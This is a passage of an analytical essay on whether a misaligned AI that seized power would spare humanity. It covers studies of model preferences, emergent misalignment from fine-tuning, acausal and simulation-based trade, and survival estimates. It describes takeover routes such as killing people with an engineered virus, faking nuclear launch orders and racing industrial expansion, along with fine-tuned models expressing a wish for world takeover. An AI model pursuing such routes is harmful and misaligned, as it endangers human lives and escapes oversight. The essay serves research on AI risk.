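That share might still go to beings the AI had designed. To be safe, people need the AI to care about them in particular. In an essay on how to treat agents whose values differ from one's own, Carlsmith distinguishes niceness from classical utilitarianism. A classical utilitarian aims to maximise total pleasure, and so in theory would turn human bodies into whatever material produces pleasure most efficiently. A nice agent, in Carlsmith's view, gives some weight to what others want, so the fact that they don't want to die is itself a reason not to kill them, and creating superior replacements wouldn't satisfy that preference.

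If an AI cared about existing people in this way, it wouldn't need to have diminishing returns to resources in order to spare them. There are only eight billion of them, and keeping them alive takes a limited amount of resources. The AI would use those resources to do so as long as their survival mattered more to it than anything else it could do with them.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks it implausible that most humans, on reflection, would want to kill people who wished to live just to free up resources for something else. Another participant argued that an AI that started with any kindness would steer its own development away from results it found horrifying. That seems plausible when the AI can foresee the result, but a series of small changes, each acceptable on its own, could still lead to a result it would have rejected at the start.

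Christiano's argument is strong enough that we should not be nearly certain a misaligned AI would have no kindness at all, but it is a much weaker reason to expect kindness in any particular AI. Its weakest step is the inference from humans to AIs, which rests on one example and on guesses about how training forms motives. The next step, from slight kindness to human survival, is sounder, provided the AI is kind toward people who already exist and has no close rivals.

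### How language models value lives

Studies of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are the closest thing to experimental evidence on what motives training produces. The evidence is indirect, because most of the relevant studies have a model choose between outcomes or judge a statement, and its answers may not match what it would do with real power. A superintelligence might also be trained quite differently, or revise its original goals.

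Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot. They showed a model two outcomes, required it to answer "A" or "B", and then asked again with the order reversed. They assumed that the model's utility for each outcome *x* varies randomly around a mean μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), and chose the values that best fitted its answers under this formula:

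P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. The formula fitted larger models better. The largest gave circular preferences, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, less than 1% of the time.

The researchers fitted a curve of the form *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of *N* lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country a model would exchange for a given number in another. The answers of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, placed the value of lives in the United States well below that of lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. They also placed the model's own well-being above that of many humans, including the average middle-class American. Larger models tended to disfavour outcomes in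 which an AI gains power by force more strongly, though some capable models were exceptions. If such answers reflected real motives, a model like GPT-4o would care about people, but perhaps less than about itself.

The questions themselves may have produced much of this pattern. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others when it compared them on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it consistently valued lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found the same problem more widely. When 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of these answers to between 48.2% and 100% of questions about their stated preferences.

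*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models to choose between patients who differed only in how culpable they were. The models overwhelmingly chose to "decide randomly". To check whether the wording mattered, the study tested four labels for this option in ten sessions each. The models still chose it at a high rate when it was labelled "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance". They chose "decline to choose" less often, but still in most trials. They decided readily when the patients differed in ways that could legitimately matter, so they weren't simply avoiding choices. But an AI could value people equally and still value all of them very little, and none of these results shows how much weight people would get against an AI's other goals.

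How models regard weaker beings is more relevant. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) gave 17 models statements that discriminate against animals because of their species, and asked whether each was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but called far fewer of them morally wrong. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick labelled 89% speciesist and 42.6% wrong, while OpenAI's o3-mini called only 22.8% wrong. Models condemned the use of animals for fur in 49% of cases and for meat in 28%.

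These answers are much like the views of ordinary people, who object more to harming animals for a luxury than for food. A superintelligence that applied the same attitude to humans might well spare them, since it would gain so little by killing them. But a chatbot's opinion of fur coats is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would treat humanity.

### When training produces hostility

Some experiments have made models worse than indifferent. Fine-tuning (further training on a comparatively small set of examples) on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, found that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on incorrect advice in a single field. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect.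 Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also caused broad misalignment.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes the typical results of fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports. The models recommend self-harm in answer to unrelated questions, or express a desire to take over the world. These answers are hostile to people, not just indifferent to them, and Christiano's argument doesn't account for spite.

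The hostility can be easy to remove or prevent. In the OpenAI study, 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment that came from training on insecure code. *Activation Oracles* fine-tuned two small models on each of the three kinds of bad advice, but made half the training data ordinary conversation. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant misalignment, in 18% of its answers, give or take 8 points.

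Training on text about well-behaved AIs offers limited protection against misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models trained on different mixtures of text about AI during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A model trained on extra text about AIs behaving well was less misaligned before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on any of three harmful datasets made all four models broadly misaligned, and no mixture consistently did better than the others. Some of the models' answers called for absolute censorship or strict enforcement of gender roles.

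This complicates the hope that AIs will pick up kindness from human writing, because human writing also contains plenty of malice they could learn. The models in these experiments are weak, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence could turn out hostile in the same way. If one did, people would not be safe just because sparing them takes few resources, since the AI would be willing to use resources to harm them.

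## Could an AI that does not care be paid to spare people?

An AI with no kindness might still spare people if someone gave it something in return. The people couldn't make this trade themselves, because after a takeover the AI could take whatever they own. The offer would have to come from someone whose resources the AI can't seize, such as aliens it meets later, civilisations it can never contact, or whoever runs the simulation it might be in.

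Writers on this subject often imagine an AI that only wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. The paperclips stand for any goal that has nothing to do with people. Such an AI would spare humanity if it expected to end up with more paperclips that way.

### Selling people to aliens

Soares rejects most hopes of this kind, but he takes ordinary trade with aliens fairly seriously. Before an AI takes Earth apart, it could scan people's brains and store the scans in case a buyer appears later. If its spacecraft met an alien civilisation that felt sorry for humanity, the aliens could buy the scans with matter, energy or paperclips, and give the people a place to live.

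This requires aliens within reach, and an AI that thinks of future buyers before it destroys what they would want. Matolcsi argues that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because closer ones would probably have conquered Earth already. Even if the AI and the aliens expanded towards each other at almost the speed of light, they would take about 50 million years to meet. The AI could keep humans alive for that long, but scans of them would be much easier to keep.

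The buyers' motives are a bigger problem. Soares expects that some aliens would buy human minds out of kindness and others for reasons people would find bizarre. Greenblatt points out that an AI can copy a scan for free, so kind aliens wouldn't need to outbid the others. But for the same reason, they couldn't stop the AI from selling more copies to someone else. So trade with aliens gives us more reason to expect an AI to store human minds than to expect anyone to treat them well.

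### Payment from civilisations that succeeded

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other does. Suppose that many civilisations build powerful AI. They might be in distant parts of the universe. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so they might also be in other branches. Some of these civilisations, the winners, align their AI and keep control of their future.

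A winner could work out what misaligned AIs elsewhere want, and which of them would spare their makers in return for some of it. It could then make paperclips in its own territory for the AIs that would. A misaligned AI that wants paperclips could work out that winners do this. It would then spare its makers, because it wants paperclips to exist even where it will never see them.

The trade works only if each side's choice depends on the other's. If winners made the paperclips whatever the AI did, it would get more by killing everyone. The AI also has to care about things it can never observe, and winners have to be willing to make the paperclips.

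### The simulation argument

In the simulation version, the AI spares people because it might be in a test. Matolcsi traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who raised it in 2007 on SL4, a message board about superhuman AI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly discussed it as "anthropic capture", in which an AI that suspects it is in a simulation tries to please whoever might be running it.

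In 2022, Soares argued that decision theory gives us no reason to expect nice things from a misaligned AI. He attacked several versions of the idea, including one where people demand half the universe and another where they threaten to punish simulated copies of the AI. Matolcsi replied in 2024 that Soares had missed the strongest version, where a rich and successful civilisation runs the simulations, asks for one planet and offers ten. It goes like this:

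1. A winner runs many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. They are realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over.
2. When a misaligned AI takes over in one of them, the winner watches what it does.
3. To pass, the AI must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people alone. It must then modify itself so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
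4. If it passes, the winner gives it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, it gets at most a computer to run on.

An AI in the real world would face the same choice without knowing whether it was in a simulation. If it modified itself as required, it could still conquer the rest of the universe. It would eventually become confident that it had never been in a simulation, but by then it could not go back on its commitment.

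How likely should a young AI think it is that it is in a simulation? Matolcsi supposes that evolved life keeps control half the time, and that each winner runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. For every two civilisations, there is then one real AI that has taken over and two simulated ones. An AI that can't tell which it is should give a probability of 2/3 to being simulated. More generally, if a share *w* of civilisations win and each winner runs *n* simulations, the probability is:

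*p* = *wn* / (*wn* + 1 − *w*)

Suppose sparing people costs the AI *c* if it is in the real world, and earns it *r* if it is in a simulation. It should spare them if:

*pr* > (1 − *p*)*c*

With *p* = 2/3, *r* = 10 planets and *c* = 1 planet, the AI expects to gain about 6.7 planets and lose about 0.3. With the same *r* and *c*, the deal is worth taking whenever *p* is above 1/11.

### What winners would have to pay

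Offering the AI one planet is not enough, since it would lose about 170 billion stars from even a month's delay. Matolcsi accepts this and says winners should offer each AI considerably more than it expects to lose.

Putting the formula for *p* into the condition gives the total that each winner must pay:

*nr* > *c*(1 − *w*) / *w*

For an AI that maximises its expected resources, the number of simulations matters only as part of the total, *nr*. A winner could run a million simulations with small rewards or one with a huge reward, and the AI would find the offers equally attractive if the totals were the same. Soares and Greenblatt therefore think the simulations add nothing to acausal trade with such an AI. Matolcsi agrees, but he would still run many simulations because the first AI to take over might reason less carefully and simply be impressed by how likely it is to be in one.

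The table uses Ord's figures for delay to show how much each winner would have to give up to rescue everyone who failed, if all endowments are the same size.

| Share of civilisations that win | Share of endowment needed to cover a month's delay | Share needed to cover a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 100 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in a million | 0.0017% | 0.02% |
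| 1 in a billion | 1.7% | 20% |

Matolcsi thinks people would readily give up one part in ten million of their resources to pay an AI to spare people. That would cover a year's delay if at least one civilisation in about 500 wins. Greenblatt conservatively guesses that evolved life controls 1% of all resources and would spend a millionth of its share on rescues, which is 50 times what a year's delay requires.

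### Are there enough winners?

Soares's main objection is that *w* could be extremely small. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of aligning AI is describing their own uncertainty, which doesn't mean that humanity succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from today. Nearly all of those branches may succeed or nearly all may fail, depending on how hard alignment is.

Suppose humanity is 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, so that only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²², succeeds. The cosmic endowment contains only about 10²² stars, so the winners couldn't trade for even one star for each failed branch, even if they gave up everything. Soares chose 75 because it is roughly the point where this trade becomes impossible, not as an estimate of humanity's position.

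Matolcsi replies that the winners needn't have branched off today. If they branched off 50 years ago, chance could have led to quite different people being born. Soares agrees that this could easily change the outcome, but he thinks winners that branched off long ago would have many other failed populations to rescue and might care less about ours.

Greenblatt makes a cleverer reply based on Soares's own career. If Soares's work lowers the risk of takeover by just one in 10 billion, and his birth depended on a little quantum luck, as it probably did, then a little luck can change humanity's chances by far more than one part in 2⁷⁵. This is a good argument against so small a figure, at least if we go back a few decades. But it doesn't show that the winners would have enough resources for a rescue. If only one branch in 10 billion won, each winner would have to give up 17% of its endowment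 to cover even a month's delay. Greenblatt himself says that odds like these would make trade difficult.

### A deal made before anyone knows who will succeed

Aliens who kept control of their own AI could also pay ours to spare us. Greenblatt imagines three planets with intelligent life, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control to its AI. The inhabitants of each planet would give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. They agree that any planet that keeps control will pay the AIs that took over the others to spare the inhabitants. Everyone then survives unless all three planets lose control, so each planet's chance of survival rises from 1/2 to 7/8.

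A planet that has succeeded no longer needs insurance, so it needs some other reason to pay. Greenblatt appeals to updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in. A successful planet that reasons this way pays because it would have wanted the deal when it might still have needed help.

Soares thinks competent civilisations would pay to save versions of themselves that went wrong, but doubts that they would pay to save us. He thinks humanity's handling of AI puts it in much the same position as a lifelong smoker with a large throat tumour, with whom nobody would share cancer insurance. Greenblatt answers that people would gladly have joined the insurance pool at the age of ten, before anyone had started smoking. Soares replies that such an agreement seems to hold only if the parties don't think too hard about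 it, because a competent civilisation could discover that it was competent by thinking a little longer. It could then spend its money on better insurance, for example against rebels within its own society who might launch a dangerous AI.

The pool also fails if its members tend to fail together. If the three planets always had the same outcome, the deal would save nobody. Greenblatt thinks that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than 0.1% of civilisations that look about as competent as ours would keep control. At 0.1%, each winner could cover a year's delay for everyone else with about two ten-millionths of its endowment. Soares thinks failures could be much more closely correlated, because alignment might be too hard for any civilisation like ours.

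I find Greenblatt more convincing on the cost. The deal can work even if civilisations' outcomes are highly correlated, since a thousandth of them winning would be plenty. It is much harder to say whether the winners would honour it, because nobody has observed another civilisation, let alone what one would do with its wealth.

### Would winners choose to rescue people?

Soares points out that winners could buy many things other than human survival. They might think people have more fun in one large universe than in two small ones, or they might prefer giant gold obelisks. And if we imagine unknown simulators, we have no particular reason to assume they reward AIs for kindness to humans rather than for making corkscrews.

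Matolcsi replies that a successful humanity wouldn't need to agree on this. Many people alive today would give up a few distant planets to save another Earth, and they could pay for it themselves. If the universe were divided equally among the eight billion people now alive, 80 of them would together own one hundred-millionth of it. That would be enough to cover a year's delay if about one civilisation in 50 won. An AI should also expect human descendants to be among those most likely to simulate an Earth that is about to build superintelligence, because they have an obvious interest in that moment of history.

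Another participant objected that misaligned AIs could run simulations too, and reward their younger selves for ignoring humans. Matolcsi thinks they would have trouble outbidding people, because some people would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, while a paperclip maximiser has no special interest in Earth.

Soares also argued that winners wouldn't know what to pay with, because one misaligned AI might want paperclips and another gold obelisks, but Matolcsi persuaded him otherwise while they were working out the terms of a bet. Winners could randomly choose which AIs to simulate or pay, in proportion to how often each kind arises. An AI with a rare goal would seldom be chosen, but it would also seldom arise, so it would face the same odds as an AI with a common goal.

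Soares still thinks the scheme amounts to selling people to aliens. A winner that lived nearby could openly offer to buy an AI's makers instead of staying hidden and testing the AI. This seems right where the winner and the AI can meet, but it doesn't cover winners that the AI can never reach, which can pay only if each side predicts the other.

### Would the AI take the offer?

An AI might be able to tell that it isn't in a simulation. Soares suggests that it could make brilliant stock trades and check whether the market reacts as it would with real people in it, or solve problems that need more computing power than a simulation is likely to have. Matolcsi agrees that people today couldn't fool a superintelligence, but argues that a civilisation with whole galaxies could, if necessary by letting life evolve on a real planet under a fake sky. An AI that began checking whether it was in a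 simulation before it had committed itself would also fail the simulators' test.

An AI might instead ignore the question, which Matolcsi considers one of the most serious objections to his proposal. Some people are very shrewd about politics and deception but would never give up anything because of an argument about simulations, and an AI might be the same. An AI with repugnant goals would also be a problem, because a decent winner couldn't give it ten planets to use as it liked. Matolcsi suggests looking for a compromise but accepts that there may not be one.

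The offer is also weakest during the takeover, when people are in the most danger. Matolcsi would reduce the reward for every person the AI kills, but an AI racing against rivals would gain far more by winning than the planets it could lose from its reward. Greenblatt adds that an AI at that stage may not predict distant civilisations well enough for acausal trade to work. Even a large reward might therefore save only the people who survive the takeover.

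### Does it depend on anything people do now?

Some writers have tried to influence a future AI directly. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) offers an unfriendly AI reasons why exterminating humanity would not serve its goals. Matolcsi says he published his proposal mainly to give a future AI evidence that civilisations like ours would run such simulations. He also promised to help pay for them if he lives to see humanity succeed.

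Other participants doubted that such a promise could bind anyone, since an adult would ignore his childhood vow to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money that way. He feared that without a promise, he would stop caring once he and his friends were safe. Others warned that acausal trade could expose people to blackmail, and he weakened his promise to allow for serious problems that nobody has noticed yet.

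Greenblatt thinks commitments made now matter only under narrow assumptions, although it may help if an AI can easily predict what people would do. If winners reason updatelessly, they will pay without having promised to. Matolcsi argues that our willingness to pay is at least evidence that others like us would pay. Soares compares this to a child who watches a firefighter rescue someone and claims some credit because he would have done the same.

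What people do now matters more through its effect on *w*. Someone has to succeed at alignment before anyone can bargain for the survival of those who failed. Habryka describes acausal trade as a multiplier on success because it lets a successful civilisation share some of its gains with others.

### Do a stored mind and an alien zoo count as survival?

Matolcsi mainly wants people to go on living and raising children on Earth. He would give up ten planets for that. If the AI instead killed everyone and ran their scanned minds in a virtual world, he would give up only two, and only if the copies had experiences like those of the originals. Soares thinks that if an AI saves people to disk and may sell them to aliens, it is fair to say the AI has killed everyone.

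A scan that nobody ever runs has no experiences, so it probably doesn't count as survival. If aliens revive someone 50 million years later, whether that counts depends on whether a copy is still the same person and whether that person would have agreed to it. Many people might prefer a late revival to none, but fewer would accept it without knowing who the buyer was.

A zoo of living humans is a clearer case of survival. The people in it have survived, however little freedom they have, unless the aliens have altered them beyond recognition.

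Winners could also recreate dead people in their own universe without giving the AI anything. Habryka thinks this would be much easier than trading for their lives, and isn't sure that trading would be better. Recreation may satisfy someone who regards a distant copy as their own survival. But it wouldn't save anyone from being killed here, so someone who wants their children to live through a takeover has a reason to prefer that winners trade with the AI.

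## How likely are people to survive a takeover?

A misaligned AI might have some motive to keep people alive, either because it cares slightly about them or because it expects someone to reward it for doing so. But people could still die if that motive were too weak, or if the AI had stronger reasons to kill them. In Redwood Research's notes on the subject, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, with a 25% chance that it would kill everyone.

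### Killing to win power or keep it

People could threaten an AI that is only a little more capable than humanity by launching missiles, sabotaging its equipment or building a rival AI. One participant in the discussion of Redwood Research's notes thinks that by far the most plausible route to extinction is an AI killing people to remove that threat. Once there were enough robots to keep it running, the AI could release an engineered virus, and the rest of its plan would no longer depend on what people did. A vastly more powerful AI could leave people alone at little risk to itself, but the participant pointed out that this requires one AI to get far ahead of everyone else very suddenly, which Greenblatt himself considers unlikely.

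Greenblatt replied that mass killing could also endanger the AI, because it would provoke a stronger response. He gave the example of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which AIs gradually gain control and then wipe out humanity. By that point, the killing makes almost no difference to their chances of success, and at every earlier stage it would have been safer to keep quietly gaining power. An AI might also need human allies for a while. And even if some killing helped, killing 90% of people might not help much more than killing 30%.

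He was also moderately persuaded by a comparison with coups, which usually kill only a small share of a country's people. Other participants objected that people who stage a coup want a population to rule, whereas an AI would not. Greenblatt answered that a ruler whose wealth comes from minerals needs few citizens. But such a ruler still needs foreign buyers, who might impose sanctions after a massacre, while an AI with its own industry wouldn't need to trade with anyone. The comparison shows that power can be seized without killing many people, but it is weaker evidence about whether an AI would bother to avoid killing them.

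Another participant worried about nuclear war, which would harm people more than it would harm an AI with enough working robots and factories to rebuild. The AI might start one by breaking into military software or faking launch orders. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of all people, with under a billion dying directly, and he saw no strong argument that the resulting nuclear winter would kill far more. The other participant accepted that his own information was years out of date. By Greenblatt's estimate, billions of people would survive, and their fate would depend on the winning AI's goals.

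Mass killing becomes more likely if there are many rogue AIs, because only one of them needs to be in a position to gain from it. If five AIs each had an independent 20% chance of being in that position, there would be a 67% chance that at least one was. An AI that expects a rival to move first also has reason to try a riskier and more violent plan. Some of these attempts would fail but could still kill many people.

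### Racing, impatience and neglect

Once AIs hold all the power, they could still kill people by expanding their industry. Paul Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Expanding a few days faster gains almost nothing for the AIs as a group, but it can win one of them a much larger share. In the rough model of delay above, an AI that protected Earth's climate would start its expansion in space with about a hundredth of the industry that a rival could build on Earth by ignoring the climate. That difference could easily decide a war. AIs that could make reliable agreements would avoid this problem, since they could all agree to hold back.

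Impatient AIs would also lose more by sparing people. A patient AI loses about two parts in 100 billion of its future resources by waiting a month. An AI that valued each year 10% less than the one before would lose nearly 1% of everything it cared about, or about 500 million times as much. Greenblatt thinks very slight motives to spare people stop being enough when an AI would lose much more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month. The loss reaches a millionth at a discount rate of about 0.001% a year. But he adds that very impatient AIs would have less reason to take over, since much of the value would have faded by the time they won. They would also be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

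An AI might also want to spare people, know that doing so would take few resources, and still fail to do it. Human organisations rarely do a good job of pursuing a very small goal unrelated to their main work, because organising anything takes time and attention. An AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better at this, and Greenblatt considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

One participant suggested another way a weak preference could fail to affect what an AI does. If someone asked an AI to choose quickly, it might say that it would spare Earth, but doing so would take many steps, and at each one the AI could switch to something it wants more. If the plan had 100 steps and the AI had a 1% chance of abandoning it at each one, it would finish the plan only 37% of the time. An AI that noticed this tendency could commit itself to the plan in advance, but only if it cared enough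 to do so.

### Preferences about humans

Training data contains so much about humans that an AI might end up with strong and peculiar preferences about them. For example, it might want to rewire everyone's brain so that they approve of it, which Greenblatt counts as death. He thinks such preferences are unlikely to last, because an AI that reflected on them would probably come to care about something less specific than the people alive now. He also thinks that if someone threatened to harm people to extort distant civilisations that care about them, the outcome would probably be worse than death.

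Weak preferences could be dangerous too. If an AI would give up a billionth of its resources to preserve Earth, it might equally give up a billionth to turn Earth into something else, such as a perfect ecosystem without humans or the most productive possible economy. A participant who raised this point saw no reason to count only the small motives that help us. Greenblatt replied that an AI could usually destroy Earth for its own purposes and still keep people alive elsewhere with few resources. That seems right as long as the AI has some separate motive to keep them alive.

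John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt in 2026, doubts that a rogue AI would weigh such costs at all. He argues that when today's AIs defy people, it is usually because they have slipped into a deluded or openly malicious persona. He therefore thinks a significant share of misaligned AIs might try to kill everyone even at great risk to themselves. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier somewhat support this idea, although they involved much weaker systems.

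Christiano thinks rivalry between AIs, killing by weak AIs during a takeover, and preferences that conflict with human survival are each more likely to kill humanity than complete indifference is. If he is right, slight concern for people in an AI would remove only one of the smaller dangers.

### Greenblatt's estimate, line by line

Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction if every human is dead within 300 years because of it, though he expects most of the deaths to come within a few years. He excludes cases where humans make an informed choice to die out or turn themselves into something very different. He gives all his figures on the assumption that a takeover has happened.

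He begins with industrial expansion:

1. There is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from its own preferences or because of trade.
2. There is a 20% chance that a small motive is not enough, because of impatience, racing or neglect. The chance that the AI has a motive and that it is enough is 85% × 80% = 68%, which he rounds to 70%.
3. There is a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning that the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for people. A motive that strong would probably overcome the obstacles in step 2, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. The result rises to 85% × 85% = 72%.
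4. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly at all, which makes survival slightly more likely again.

This leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. To get the expected share of people killed, he adds 15 percentage points for extinction, 7 for other cases where a large share die, and about 7 for cases where a smaller share do, for a total of 29%, or roughly 30%.

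He estimates an 8% chance that the AI's hostile or strange preferences lead it to kill many people, including a 4% chance that it kills everyone. If industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone anyway, he expects the takeover itself to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

The table puts these figures together. Greenblatt gives no expected share for hostile preferences, so the 7% is based on the assumption that about three quarters of people die in cases where many but not all do.

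| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 29% |
| Hostile or strange preferences | 4% | 7% |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% |
| All three | 22% | 50% |

Adding up the columns would count some people's deaths twice. If the causes are independent, we can instead multiply the chances of escaping each one. The chance that humanity avoids extinction is:

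85% × 96% × 95% ≈ 78%

The expected share of people who survive is:

71% × 93% × 75% ≈ 50%

Greenblatt rounds the chance of extinction up to 25%. He estimates that 35% of people die in the remaining 75% of cases, which adds about 25 percentage points, for the same total of 50%.

### What changes if an input is wrong

The 85% is the most disputed input. Greenblatt's notes don't fully derive it, but in the comments he gave separate estimates for its two parts, using a threshold of one ten-billionth of the AI's resources. He put the chance that an AI would care that much for its own reasons at 35%, and the chance that trade would give it enough incentive at 75%. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

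1 − 65% × 25% ≈ 84%

That is almost his original figure. But the 75% applies only if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers it more to do something else with people. Greenblatt also agrees that the two parts are correlated, because both become less likely if humans, on reflection, wouldn't help strangers in distant civilisations. Both points suggest a figure below 84%. Elsewhere in the discussion, he gave roughly 50% for the AI's own kindness, so his estimate of that part is not very stable.

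Another commenter on Redwood Research's notes put the chance of an AI caring even a little about people, for any reason, at no more than 10–15%. He gave about 1% to preferences from training, 1% to trade with human civilisations that succeeded at alignment, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. His figure for training is low mainly because getting an AI to care about people in the right way would require alignment to go very well, in which case there would probably have been no takeover. The estimates cover only AIs that have taken over, which are likely to be worse than the average AI.

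A participant in the discussion on Redwood Research's notes put the chance of survival at no more than 50% through trade and about 25% through kindness, and leaned toward much lower figures for both. If the two were independent, the chance of survival through at least one of them would be at most about 62.5%.

We can see what difference this makes by calling the chance of some motive *m* and keeping Greenblatt's other figures. He thinks an AI with all the power and no motive to spare people would kill everyone, so humanity escapes extinction by industry with probability *m*. The other two causes then give:

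Chance of extinction = 1 − 0.91*m*

Expected share killed = 1 − 0.58*m*

| Chance of some motive (*m*) | Chance of extinction | Expected share killed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 42% |
| 85% (Greenblatt's figure) | 22% | 50% |
| 62.5% (the upper limits combined) | 43% | 64% |
| 15% (the commenter's highest figure) | 86% | 91% |
| 10% (the commenter's lowest figure) | 91% | 94% |

The chance of extinction depends mostly on *m*, but even when *m* is 100%, meaning every AI has a motive to spare people, 42% of people still die on average. The takeover itself causes most of these deaths. With *m* back at 85%, a takeover that killed 60% of people on average instead of 25% would raise the expected share killed from 50% to 74%. If the takeover killed nobody, the share would fall to 34%. So much of the danger would remain even if there were a very strong argument that sparing people takes few resources.

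One participant thought Greenblatt had step 2 backwards, because an agent without diminishing returns normally spends nothing on its lesser preferences. An AI that slightly preferred a world with humans might still prefer one more galaxy of whatever it wanted most. Greenblatt replied that by a small motive he means one strong enough for the AI to give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources. That answers the objection to the 20%, but it makes the 85% harder to defend, since fewer AIs will have a motive that strong.

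After further reflection, Greenblatt raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. He said he had become a little more pessimistic largely because he was uncertain about what should count as extinction. If the 25% refers to industrial expansion alone, as his original 15% did, the same calculation gives about a 32% chance of extinction from all causes, with about 57% of people killed in expectation.

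### Other published estimates

Most other writers give only one or two figures, and they often estimate different things. The estimates in this table are all conditional on a takeover having happened.

| Who | Chance that everyone dies | Chance that most people, or billions, die | Expected share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Yudkowsky | Overwhelmingly likely (no figure) | — | — |
| Levin, 2026 | — | — | About 89% |
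| Greenblatt, in an earlier comment | 25–50% | — | — |
| Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's notes | About 25% | — | About 50% |
| Christiano, replying to Soares | — | About 50% | — |
| Christiano, from his 2023 guesses | — | 50% | About 50% |

Greenblatt's earlier range is his probability that "we all die" would be a good description of the result if an AI with almost totally alien goals took over. He includes some cases where a tiny fraction of humanity survives, so the range is not directly comparable with his later 25% for literal extinction, and the difference doesn't show that he became more optimistic.

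Soares and Yudkowsky haven't published a precise probability that people would survive a takeover. Soares has said he isn't arguing with high confidence against humanity getting a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid converted into a computer. But a colleague at MIRI said he would be surprised if Soares gave such outcomes even a 10% chance.

The second row for Christiano follows from the 2023 guesses discussed earlier. By "most" people he meant more than half of humanity, and he said the chance of that many dying was close to his estimate of the expected share killed. His 22% for a takeover is the sum of a 15% chance that AIs built by humans take over and a 7% chance that those AIs stay under control but build smarter ones that take over.

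Levin expects superintelligence either to kill very few people, because it is constrained or well enough aligned, or to kill nearly everyone. He gives three reasons for doubting that the death toll would fall somewhere in between:

- People would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil. They would then either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them.
- Armies, hospitals and power grids keep the number of deaths down until they fail, after which it can rise very quickly.
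- Only a narrow range of capabilities and intentions would lead an AI to kill about half of humanity. He compares this to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board, while only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50%.

The comparison with airliners is weak because an AI, unlike a plane crash, can choose when to stop killing. It might kill the people who threatened it and leave the rest, or use a bioweapon to cause chaos among its opponents without trying to kill everyone. Levin's first point is more convincing, since an AI that had already killed billions would have given the survivors strong reason to oppose it, but a sufficiently powerful AI could safely ignore them.

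Levin's probabilities also have to be read carefully. He gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or only a tiny fraction of humanity lives on in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These add up to 100% because they cover every future he considers, including those without a takeover. They fit his 89% if a takeover happens in exactly the first two cases, and if half of humanity dies on average in the second:

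(29% + 8% × 50%) / 37% ≈ 89%

On that reading, Levin gives almost no probability to a takeover that kills hardly anyone, which is what people who believe in a merciful AI expect. This explains much of the difference between his estimate and Greenblatt's.

Other people have given estimates that don't suppose a takeover has happened:

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Levin, 2026 | 29% that everyone dies or only a tiny fraction of humanity survives |
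| A participant replying to Christiano | 24% for a takeover, and 15–20% that everyone dies |
| Christiano, 2023 | 11% that most people die because of a takeover |
| Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research | 35% for a takeover in the next ten years |

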